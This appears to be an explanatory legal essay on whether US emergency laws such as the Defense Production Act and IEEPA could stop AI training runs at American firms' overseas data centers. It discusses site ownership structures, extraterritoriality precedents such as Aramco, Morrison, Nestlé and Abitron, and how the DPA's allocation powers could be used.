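# Can US emergency laws stop AI training at American companies' sites abroad?

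## What would an order to stop AI training abroad have to reach?

American AI companies use data centers in many countries, some their own and some rented from foreign firms. A US president who judged a model too dangerous to finish might want to stop its training at any of these sites. A halt order is a US government order to stop a training run, or to stop using a computing site for training. No president has issued one, so any account of how far one could reach has to rely on the text of statutes, court decisions about similar orders, and earlier presidents' use of the same powers.

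The obvious candidates for such an order are two emergency statutes, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The DPA lets the president direct private industry for national defense, chiefly by requiring companies to fill government orders first and by controlling how materials, services and facilities are distributed. Congress wrote it to get things made, so it is not well suited to an order to stop work. IEEPA lets the president, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, block or prohibit dealings that involve foreign property. Most US economic sanctions rest on IEEPA, and some already bind people and companies outside the United States.

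How either statute would apply to a particular data center depends on who owns it, who runs it, who pays for the chips, and where the people who give the machines instructions are located.

### A training run and the people who can stop it

Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities. A program feeds the model text, images or practice tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) slightly to improve the score. For a leading model, this cycle repeats for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), wired together to work as one machine. Inference, by contrast, is running a finished model to answer users' requests. The same chips can generally do both, so a site that only runs models today could start training one without new construction.

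Engineers begin a training run by sending a job to scheduling software, which assigns it a block of chips. An engineer in San Francisco can launch a job in Abu Dhabi, watch its progress and cancel it over a network connection. Chips fail often at this scale, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the model at that point, from which the engineers can restart.

That engineer can end a run within minutes by typing a command. The company that operates the site can end it by cutting the network connection or shutting down the machines. The owner of the chips, often a cloud company separate from the owner of the building, can end it by suspending the customer's account. The power supplier can also end it, but cutting the electricity stops everything in the building, including models that local hospitals or ministries may be using.

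None of these steps destroys the model. Whoever holds the latest checkpoint can load it onto other chips and resume training, losing only the work done since the last save. An order that stops one job at one site therefore only pauses training, and the pause will be short if the company has spare capacity in a third country. To do more than that, the order has to bind the people who control the checkpoint as well as those who control the machines.

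A government that wants to stop training but leave inference alone also needs someone who can tell them apart. The customer's engineers know what they launched. A landlord can measure power draw and network traffic, which give hints, but may not be able to see the customer's code. An order addressed only to the landlord may therefore force it to choose between cutting off the customer entirely and doing nothing.

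### Overseas sites in late 2026

The biggest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati AI firm G42 leads it, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. The American partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the developer had completed the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* identifies the developer as Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, and reports that the facility is starting commissioning, the testing before regular use.

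How the partners will use the machines is less clear. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. That describes inference but does not exclude training. The layout may also change. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and The Straits Times cites people familiar with the plans who expect the later phases to spread across several locations. A halt order could therefore go out of date quickly if it identified its target by address, but not if it named a company and an activity.

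The parties to a site can change quickly, as they did at Narvik in northern Norway. Under the 2025 plan described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the London-based computing firm Nscale would build the site and own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI would be among the first customers. The plan called for 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would serve about 87,000 chips. Nscale's *Stargate Norway* describes a facility designed for training frontier models (the most capable ones), and for fine-tuning and inference.

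Most of the ownership and tenancy in that plan has since changed. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Aker and Nscale agreed in March 2026 to fold their joint venture into Nscale, and that Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. In April, Nscale (2026) announced that it would install more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips at Narvik for Microsoft in 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion to the site, and that OpenAI had discussed renting there but never reached an agreement. OpenAI told ITPro that it would instead get computing power in Norway through Microsoft. That may explain why Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still named OpenAI as the customer in September. The builders in Fenstad's article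 are due to finish three buildings, totaling 100 megawatts, in 2027.

If OpenAI trained a model at Narvik under these arrangements, the work would involve several companies, of which only OpenAI and Microsoft are American. OpenAI's own engineers could cancel the job. Microsoft, which holds the rental contract, could cut off OpenAI's access, and Nscale could cut off Microsoft's. The staff who look after the buildings may answer to another company. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, have formed a joint venture to manage the facilities. The site would also depend on Norway's electricity supply.

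Microsoft's position at Sines, in Portugal, is similar. Nscale has installed more than 12,600 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips for Microsoft there, in a building on a campus that another firm, Start Campus, runs (Nscale, 2026). Nscale plans to add more than 66,000 Rubin chips from late 2027. The stated purpose is to serve Microsoft's European customers, which suggests mostly inference, but a customer who rents computing power from Microsoft could use it for training.

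In the UAE, by contrast, Microsoft has its own data centers. It puts its capital spending on them at more than $4.6 billion from 2023 to the end of 2025. The US Commerce Department licensed the company to bring in advanced chips equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s (an older chip used as a unit of measure), and later the equivalent of 60,400 more. The second batch was to go into Microsoft's own buildings, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region*. Microsoft uses its chips there to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself, which is inference again. The company also has a research lab in Abu Dhabi that has helped train models for languages such as those spoken in Malawi and Kenya, on a far smaller scale than a frontier training run.

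Microsoft also relies on Emirati partners. It has invested $1.5 billion in G42 shares, and G42's subsidiary Khazna is delivering a further 200 megawatts for the two firms' joint expansion. A news report carried by LexisNexis said the first of that capacity would come online by the end of 2026. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, reports that Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in the region by 2030, partly on larger data centers. So even within one country, an order to Microsoft could involve buildings it owns, capacity that a partner delivers, and a partner in which it is only a shareholder.

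In Saudi Arabia, American officials would also have to find out which company to order. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts in October 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for a US customer that Humain has not named. That customer is the party American officials could most easily command, since Humain, which owns the machines, belongs to the Saudi state.

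Narvik is the only one of these sites with an explicit statement that its builder had frontier training in mind, and none of the announcements mentions a frontier run in progress. Based on the public record, stopping such a run abroad is mostly a problem for 2027 and after, but the chips now being installed would make it a real one.

### Four cases

A US company that owns a site abroad usually does so through a branch, a subsidiary or a joint venture. A foreign branch is legally part of the US company, so its contracts and staff are the company's own. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, incorporated under another country's law, that a US company owns or controls. It has its own directors, who owe duties under the local law, and it can own property and be sued in its own name. A joint venture is a company that two or more firms own together, under an agreement that sets who appoints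 the directors and which decisions need unanimous consent. A US company can also rent, in which case it owns nothing at the site.

Whether a company operates abroad through a branch or a subsidiary can make a large legal difference, even though the two can run identical buildings with identical chips. Companies seldom mention the legal form when they announce an investment. Four simplified cases show how it can matter. In each, the US company is incorporated in Delaware, headquartered in California, and training a large model at a data center in a friendly country.

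1. The US company runs the data center as a foreign branch. It owns the building and the chips directly, and the technicians on site work for it. No other company stands between headquarters and the machines.

2. A wholly owned foreign subsidiary runs the data center. The US parent holds all the shares and chooses the directors, but the subsidiary owns the chips, employs the technicians and has signed the electricity contract. Most of those technicians are citizens of the host country.

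3. A joint venture runs the data center, and the US company holds a minority of the shares, say 30 percent. A local partner holds the rest and appoints most of the directors. The US company may have a veto over some decisions, such as the annual budget, but a right to block a decision is not a right to order the machines off.

4. A foreign company owns the building and the chips, and the US company rents them. Its engineers launch and monitor the training jobs from California. Nobody at the site works for the US company, and the owner may have no office or property in the United States.

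Real projects rarely match one case. Microsoft's own data centers in the UAE fall under case 1 or case 2, depending on which legal entity holds them. Its shares in G42 resemble case 3, because someone else controls that firm. Narvik and Sines are versions of case 4, though the American tenant may pass the capacity on to another American company. A training run can also fall under two cases, for example when a subsidiary's technicians keep the chips working while engineers at the parent's headquarters control the job.

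### Making a rule and making it stick

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for certain conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to obey those rules, which normally ends at its own border. For example, the United States can make it a crime for its citizens to do certain things in Norway, but it cannot send marshals to arrest them there unless Norway agrees.

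American officials enforcing a halt order therefore could not lawfully enter a data center in Narvik or Abu Dhabi and shut it down without the host government's consent. In the United States, they can fine a company that has assets there, prosecute an executive who lives in or returns to the country, or ask a federal court to order people under its jurisdiction to stop the training. Those people might be able to stop a run on another continent remotely, because they can send the cancel command over the same network used to start it.

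The four cases differ sharply in how easily a US order could reach someone able to stop the run. In case 4, which looks the most foreign on paper, the people who control the job are in California, where an American court can easily reach them. In case 1, an order can reach the company itself, which can instruct its staff abroad. In case 2, the government would probably have to work through the parent, which can press the subsidiary's directors and eventually replace them. The training run may finish before that happens, and the host country may forbid the directors to comply. In case 3, the US company lacks the votes to replace the directors. If the partner's own staff control the job and the checkpoints, there may be no one in the United States who can stop the run.

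## When does an American statute apply outside the United States?

To enforce an order halting training abroad, the government has to show both that the court has jurisdiction over the company and that the statute behind the order covers the conduct. A court in California can have jurisdiction over a company and still find that the statute does not cover what the company does in Norway. A president acting under a statute has only the power it gives, so a halt order can extend no farther abroad than the provision it rests on.

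Congress can pass laws about conduct in other countries, and it has often done so. More often, it does not say where a law applies. Courts then use the presumption against extraterritoriality, the rule that a US statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

Judges give two reasons for the rule. Members of Congress usually have domestic problems in mind when they vote, so a domestic reading is more likely to match what they intended. A US law that governs conduct in another country may also conflict with that country's law, and courts want Congress, not judges, to decide whether to risk that. For example, Norwegian law governs the data centers in Narvik. If an American judge applied a statute to them when Congress hadn't addressed conduct abroad, the judge would be overriding Norwegian law based on a guess about what Congress wanted. Both reasons are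 just as strong when the activity abroad is dangerous.

### An American engineer in Saudi Arabia

The best example is an employment case, the Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), usually called *Aramco*. Boureslan, a naturalized US citizen born in Lebanon, joined an Aramco subsidiary in Houston in 1979. A year later he moved at his own request to the parent company in Saudi Arabia, and it dismissed him in 1984. He sued in Texas, alleging that the companies had harassed and fired him because of his race, religion and national origin, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids. Both companies were Delaware corporations, and the Texas court's power over them was not in dispute.

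Boureslan lost by six votes to three because the majority found no clear sign that Title VII applied abroad. He and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, relied on two passages. One defined commerce to include trade between a state and any place outside it. The majority called this boilerplate, common to many statutes that no court had applied overseas. The other exempted employers with respect to foreigners working outside any state. Boureslan's lawyers argued that Congress had no reason to exempt foreigners abroad unless the law covered Americans abroad. The inference is fair, and the majority granted that the evidence had some value. But the text did not distinguish American employers from foreign ones, so under Boureslan's reading, Title VII would also have covered a French company employing an American in France.

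The majority also looked for provisions that a law would need in order to apply abroad. It found that the EEOC could demand documents and witnesses only from places in the United States, and that Title VII did not address employers whose host country required what the act prohibited. Lawyers can look for the same kinds of provisions in any statute that a president might use for a halt order.

The EEOC, the agency responsible for the act, sided with Boureslan, but that did not help him. It had put its view into formal guidance only some 24 years after the act passed, and had earlier suggested the opposite. Justice Scalia, who thought courts owed agencies more deference than the majority did, still agreed that mere implications in the text could not overcome the presumption. Courts would be similarly skeptical if government lawyers first claimed that an old statute applied worldwide just before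 a halt order.

Congress changed the law within eight months. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended Title VII to US citizens working abroad. If an American employer controls a company incorporated abroad, the law presumes that the employer itself committed any discrimination by that company. Control depends on how closely the two firms' operations are linked, whether they share management, whether one runs labor relations for both, and whether they have common ownership or financial control. Foreign employers that no American employer controls remain exempt. An employer also has a defense if obeying Title VII would break the law of the country where the workplace is.

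Congress already had a model in its age-discrimination law, which the Supreme Court had quoted in *Aramco* as an example of how to write a statute that applies abroad. A statute on AI training could use the same design. It would cover a foreign branch directly, and a wholly owned subsidiary because its American parent controls it. It would probably not cover a joint venture in which the American company held 30 percent, or a foreign landlord. The duty would fall on the American parent, which a US court can punish, and not on the foreign company.

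### Why citizenship alone is not enough

An older case seems at first to point the other way. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in Paris, ignored subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A 1926 act allowed federal courts to summon citizens from abroad through American consuls, and to seize their property in the United States if they refused. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines totaling $60,000, which the government could collect from his property there. The justices reasoned that a citizen abroad still owes duties to his country, and that enforcing them in this way did not infringe France's rights.

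*Blackmer* differs from *Aramco* because the 1926 act expressly covered citizens in foreign countries, and Title VII at the time did not. *Blackmer* establishes that Congress can command an American abroad, but a court still needs evidence that Congress has done so. The command was also easy for France to tolerate, because it required Blackmer to come home and testify but didn't require anyone in Paris to change anything. An order to shut down a data center near Paris would have much larger effects there.

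*Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949) shows that American connections count for little when a statute does not say whether it applies abroad. Filardo, a US citizen, worked as a cook for an American contractor that was doing construction for the US government in Iraq and Iran. He claimed overtime under the Eight Hour Law, which covered every contract to which the United States was a party. The Court ruled against him because it saw no sign that Congress meant to regulate working hours in other countries. The law did not distinguish between citizens and foreigners, so applying it in Iraq and Iran would have set the hours of local laborers too. A halt order would raise a similar difficulty at a site where most technicians are local citizens.

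Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Aramco*, read *Foley Bros.* as a milder precedent than the majority did. The Court in *Foley Bros.* had examined the law's history and how officials had applied it, which suggested to him that the presumption against applying statutes abroad should decide a case only when all other evidence of Congress's intent fails to. He would have kept the strict version for laws that displace another country's rules and applied a weaker one to laws about Americans employed by American firms. A halt order could be hard to classify under this approach, which the majority rejected, because it would address an American company but stop activity that the host country permits and may have helped to finance.

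### The two-step test

The modern test began with the Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd.* (2010). For decades, lower courts had tried to work out whether Congress would have wanted the securities laws to cover a particular foreign deal. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that a statute does not apply abroad without a clear indication that it does. Much of the alleged fraud had taken place in Florida, but the investors had bought their shares in Australia. The Court decided that the antifraud provision's main concern, or "focus", was the purchase and sale of securities. Because the investors had bought their shares in Australia, the alleged fraud in Florida did not make the case a domestic one.

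Congress also responded to *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd.* According to a commentary on the decision, the Dodd-Frank Act soon authorized the US government and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not private investors, to sue over foreign transactions. Congress can therefore extend a statute to foreign conduct for government enforcement alone, which is all that a power to halt AI training would need.

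Six years later, the Supreme Court turned this reasoning into a general procedure in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community had sued an American tobacco company under RICO, the federal racketeering law, over an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. Under the procedure, a court first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds one, the statute covers foreign conduct within any limits Congress set, and the court does not need to identify the statute's focus.

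If there is no such indication, the court applies the focus test. It identifies the statute's focus and then determines where the conduct relevant to that focus occurred. The case is domestic if that conduct occurred in the United States and outside the statute if it occurred in another country, regardless of where other events took place.

Under *RJR Nabisco*, a law can apply abroad without using the words "outside the United States" if its structure makes that clear. RICO punishes patterns of other crimes, and some of those crimes, including money laundering by US nationals, expressly cover acts abroad. The justices therefore held that RICO's criminal provisions extend as far abroad as those crimes do. But courts apply the test to each provision separately. A 4–3 majority found that RICO's provision for private lawsuits required an injury in the United States, although the prohibitions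 it enforces extend further. The DPA and IEEPA each contain several powers, so showing that one applies abroad would not show that the others do.

Critics find the second step too loose. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* cites the law professor Lea Brilmayer, who pointed out that Congress has to be emphatic at the first step, while judges decide which domestic contacts count at the second. Their choice of a statute's focus can settle the case, and statutes do not specify what their focus is.

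An older precedent, *United States v. Bowman* (1922), may help prosecutors. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of men who had plotted at sea to defraud a shipping corporation that the US government owned. Clopton (2011) says the decision seemingly created an exception to the presumption for some crimes. The Court's reasoning concerned offenses against the government itself, which can cause harm wherever they are committed. Prosecutors might compare defying a halt order to that kind of offense, but they would first need a valid order, and *Bowman* does not give the government the power to issue one.

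### Which American conduct counts

A patent case shows how the government could win at the second step. ION Geophysical made parts for an ocean-floor surveying system in the United States and shipped them to companies abroad. Those companies assembled the parts and competed with WesternGeco, which owned the patents and lost ten survey contracts as a result. A jury awarded WesternGeco $93.4 million in lost profits. The Supreme Court held in *WesternGeco LLC v. ION Geophysical Corp.* (2018) that awarding these lost foreign profits was a domestic application of the patent law. The relevant provision prohibits supplying certain components from the United States, as ION had done, and the majority considered what happened overseas afterward incidental. Two justices thought the patent law did not allow this kind of award, but they agreed that the presumption did not bar it.

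In *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe* (2021), the Supreme Court held that general corporate activity, such as decision-making, cannot by itself make a case domestic. Six people from Mali alleged that traffickers had taken them to Ivory Coast as child slaves to work on cocoa farms. They sued Nestlé USA and Cargill under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in federal court. The companies owned no farms there, but they bought the farms' cocoa and provided training, fertilizer, tools and cash. To show that the case was domestic, the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had made or approved every major operational decision in the United States. Eight of the nine justices found this insufficient, because nearly all the help had reached the farms in Ivory Coast.

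In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held that likely effects in the United States are not enough to bring foreign conduct under American trademark law. Hetronic, an American maker of radio remote controls for construction equipment, sued its former European distributors for selling products under its trademarks. A jury awarded about $96 million for sales around the world, and an appeals court upheld the award because the sales had substantial effects in the United States. All nine justices voted to set that judgment aside, but they split 5–4 over the test. Justice Sotomayor and three colleagues would have treated a case as domestic if consumer confusion, the harm Congress cared about, was likely to occur in the United States. The majority required the infringing use of the trademark to occur there. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that a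 test based on likely effects would leave the presumption against extraterritoriality with little force.

*Abitron* also weakened the best precedent for applying US law to Americans whose conduct abroad causes harm at home. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the Court had applied US trademark law to an American who made and sold fake Bulova watches in Mexico, some of which turned up for repair in the United States. The *Abitron* majority described *Steele* as narrow and tied to its facts, which included essential steps the seller took in the United States.

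In the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026), the law professor William Dodge argues that *Abitron* changed the test it claimed to apply. In *Morrison*, the Court had looked to where the transaction took place and disregarded the fraudulent conduct in Florida, but *Abitron* made the location of conduct decisive again. Dodge, who filed a brief supporting the view that lost, warns that this can exclude cases Congress wanted to cover when it legislated to prevent harmful effects. A halt order could easily be such a case, because the government's most natural argument would be that a model trained in Abu Dhabi could harm people in Ohio. Under a statute with no clear foreign reach, that argument is no longer enough.

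### Does a decision at headquarters count?

If a statute doesn't say whether it applies abroad, the government's strongest argument would be that a halt order is domestic. The order goes to a Delaware company at its California headquarters. It forbids executives there to authorize a training run and requires them to cancel one that has started. The company can comply entirely from California. On this view, what happens to the chips in Norway is, like the use of the survey ships in *WesternGeco*, a foreign consequence of conduct that the law regulates at home.

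The company would reply that the order is aimed at the computation abroad, not at the decision in San Francisco to run it. If a domestic decision were enough to make the resulting foreign activity domestic, almost anything an American company does abroad would count as domestic, because large companies make their main decisions at headquarters. The plaintiffs' theory in *Nestlé* had this problem, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in its analysis, *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe* (2021).

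The government could answer that *Nestlé* concerned decision-making in general, while a halt order targets a single decision about one training run. WilmerHale reads the opinion as leaving open whether a specific decision could count. That gives the government some room, but perhaps not much. According to the case note *US Supreme Court Holds Claims Against US Corporations for Aiding and Abetting*, the justices reversed even though the appeals court had relied on the companies' financing decisions in the United States, which are narrower than running a business. *Nestlé* also differs from a halt case in ways that favor the government. Other people ran the farms, whereas an AI company runs its own training job. The plaintiffs were private parties seeking damages under a statute that does not expressly regulate any conduct.

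A more serious weakness in the government's argument is that courts look for the focus of the statute, which the president cannot change by wording the order differently. ION's shipments counted as domestic conduct because Congress had specifically prohibited supplying components from the United States. If a statute regulates the use of industrial facilities, an order under it that mentions only "decisions" still depends on a power over facilities, and the facility is in Norway. If the statute regulates transactions, or services that Americans provide, the government can point to conduct in California that Congress chose to control.

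The headquarters argument is therefore weak if all that happened in the United States was an executive's approval, but much stronger if people there did what the statute regulates.

### Jobs launched from California

In the fourth case described earlier, the American company rents its machines from a foreign owner. The physical computation happens abroad, but engineers in California write the training code, send it to the site and direct the run hour by hour, adjusting settings as it proceeds.

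A lawsuit against Cisco offers the closest parallel. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that the company had helped Chinese security services build a surveillance system called Golden Shield. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*, they alleged that Cisco engineers in San Jose, California, supported and trained the officers using the system in China. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated the claim against the company as domestic because much of its alleged conduct had occurred in the United States. The judges reached the opposite result for two Cisco executives because the complaint did not connect their own actions closely enough to the country.

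In June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, holding that courts may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The justices repeated the rule from *Nestlé* about general corporate activity, but they did not decide the case on where the engineers did their work. A government lawyer could still borrow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning but could not claim that the Supreme Court had approved it.

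The company could cite *Microsoft Corp. v. AT&T Corp.* (2007) as precedent. Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows from the United States to foreign manufacturers, which copied the software onto computers they sold abroad. The Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied the installed copies from the United States, because the manufacturers had made them overseas. Similarly, when the company sends training code from California to Narvik, the site's machines copy it onto thousands of chips and run it there, producing the model's parameters abroad. The comparison is imperfect, since the manufacturers worked on their own after receiving the master copy, while the engineers in California keep control of the training job.

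Even when the facts are undisputed, a court may have trouble deciding where a remotely controlled activity takes place. Justice Jackson, who joined the majority in *Abitron*, discussed a similar problem in a separate opinion. In her example, a German company sells handbags in Germany under a name that resembles an American brand, and American students buy some and later resell them at home. In her view, the German company is then using its mark in the United States, even though it has never acted there, because a mark is legally "used" wherever it identifies the product's maker. By the same reasoning, an engineer's location may not settle where a training run takes place. Under a law against operating an unlicensed computing facility, the violation might occur in Narvik, where the facility is, while under a law against directing a training run, it would more naturally occur at the engineer's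 desk in California. Courts faced a related question when prosecutors sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland but could retrieve from the United States.

If Congress had prohibited directing a training run or supplying technical services to one, a court would probably treat an order to the California engineers as domestic. If the statute covered only facilities or equipment, the order would probably fail, even though the engineers could end the run in minutes. Neither prediction is certain, because lower courts have had few chances to apply *Abitron* to work that people control over a network.

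A company that expected a halt order could also weaken the domestic link by transferring control of the job to staff in its London office and letting software at the site restart the run after failures. The conduct left in California might then be little more than the kind of executive approval that was not enough in *Nestlé*. If the engineers in London were US citizens, Congress could still command them there, as it commanded Blackmer in Paris, but the president would need a statute that clearly applied to Americans abroad.

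## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop work?

A president could not use the Defense Production Act to halt a training run in Norway unless the act also allowed a halt in Texas. Foreign law and the presumption against extraterritoriality would not be obstacles in Texas, so the outcome there depends only on what the act lets a president order. Read literally, its wording is broad enough to cover a halt order. But Congress wrote the act to deal with shortages, and a government that stops a training run because the model is dangerous may not face a shortage.

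Congress passed the act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. It originally had seven titles, which included powers to requisition property and to control wages and prices, but Congress had let four of them lapse by 1953. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I, the only one that could support a halt order, lets the president give orders to companies. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to help them expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including one to collect information, which the Biden administration used to require reports on AI training.

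### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The main provision of Title I is section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Priority in contracts and orders*. It grants three powers in one sentence.

The president can require a company to put contracts that promote the national defense ahead of its other contracts. A government agency or its contractor marks an order as "rated", and the supplier has to fill it before unrated work. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls this power the act's workhorse. Agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services.

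A large enough rated order could stop a training run indirectly. If a cloud company were renting its Texas cluster to an AI developer and the Pentagon placed a rated order for the whole cluster for three months, the cloud company would have to evict the developer. But the Pentagon would have to pay for the capacity and have some defense use for it, and the developer could resume from its last checkpoint on other chips. A developer that owned its cluster and didn't rent out computing power might be able to refuse the order, because Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

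To make priority effective, the president can also require a company to accept a contract it does not want. Government lawyers might try to use this power to impose a contract under which a developer agrees not to train. The Act's text fits this use poorly. The power exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning that one contract is performed ahead of another, and a developer training its own model isn't filling an order that the government's contract could be put ahead of.

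Lawyers also disagree about whether the government can make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has noted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. Rozenshtein reports that Baker himself thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this, and that it did not. A paid promise to leave machines idle is even less like anything an AI company sells.

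The third power, allocation authority, lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. This power does not depend on a contract or a customer, so the government could address an order directly to whoever runs the cluster. The power covered only materials and facilities until Congress added "services" in 1991.

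Two other parts of Title I look less useful. Section 101(c) lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. Data centers use a lot of electricity, but the president would have to find that what he allocated was scarce and essential to producing or conserving energy, and AI chips are not. Section 102 prohibits hoarding materials that the president designates as scarce, as President Trump did with medical supplies in March 2020. A developer that runs its chips day and night is not hoarding them in any ordinary sense.

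### National defense, services and facilities

An allocation order has to promote the national defense, which the act defines through a list of programs. The list covers military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. A government that feared a model's hacking skills would probably rely on infrastructure protection, since a model that could break into power grids or payment systems would threaten critical infrastructure.

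Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. The Congressional Research Service lists uses of the act for pandemic supplies, clean energy technology, minerals and natural gas. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets both parties subsidize industries they favor. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that frontier AI has nothing to do with national defense. It could more easily point out that all of these programs aimed to produce or secure more of something.

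The act defines facilities as buildings, structures and other improvements to land, except farms, places of worship and private homes, together with services related to their use. A data center clearly qualifies. The chips inside count as materials, a term that covers components and finished products. Services include any effort needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". The president decides which technologies are critical, so he could make model training count as a service by designating AI a critical technology.

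A government lawyer could therefore describe the same training run as the use of a building, the use of chips, or the work of the engineers and cloud staff who keep it running. The choice matters because Congress put a special condition on controlling materials.

### The condition for controlling the civilian market

Under section 101(b), the president may not use these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs for it any other way would disrupt its normal civilian distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship.

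The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a general requirement for using Title I. The statute's wording is narrower. It requires findings only for controlling general distribution, and it mentions materials but not services or facilities. An order that barred large training runs on a few named clusters would leave anyone free to buy and sell chips, so the government could reasonably argue that it needed no findings. An order covering every advanced chip in the country would be much harder to defend without findings, even if the government called the chips part of a facility.

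If a court did require the findings, the president could make them quickly. In March 2020, an executive order found in one sentence that the health resources needed for the pandemic, including protective equipment and ventilators, met the section 101(b) criteria, and it let the health secretary identify more. But that order responded to an actual shortage, with hospitals running out of masks. A similar finding for AI chips could probably satisfy the first condition, because the armed forces want advanced chips and the supply is tight. The second condition would be harder to satisfy, because the government would have to identify a defense need for chips that it could not otherwise meet, and it would be stopping the training run for a different reason.

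### What a halt order would look like

The government's best argument relies on the Commerce Department's regulation. Congress required agencies with allocation authority to publish standards for using it, and Commerce's current standards date from a rule by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). The current text, in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders the government expects to place. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of something that may go to a specific use. A directive requires a person to take or refrain from certain actions. Under the regulation, for example, a directive can make a person stop producing an item or "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities".

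A halt order could follow that example closely. It might say that from January 15 to April 15, 2027, no operator of a listed data center may use it for a training run that takes more than 10^27 computing operations in total. Inference and smaller runs could continue. Operators would have to offer the freed capacity to government agencies and their contractors, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in the software that runs power grids. Commerce could send the order to each company, or bind a whole class of companies at once by publishing it in the Federal Register. Any company that could not comply fully would have to notify Commerce immediately and comply as far as possible.

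The government would argue that a cluster is a facility, that protecting infrastructure is national defense, and that Congress let the president attach any conditions he considered appropriate. It could add that the power to decide who may use a facility must include the power to exclude users. This is a respectable reading of a law written for wartime. The law professor Dan Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control".

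The rest of the regulation is less helpful to the government. Commerce may use allocation only when there is too little of a material, service or facility to meet defense requirements through priority orders, or when relying on priority orders would cause a severe and prolonged disruption in supplies for the normal economy. It must first prepare a plan that describes the supply problem, states a specific objective, lists the facilities and estimates the effect on the civilian market. The plan must also include a written determination that the program supported by the allocation promotes the national defense.

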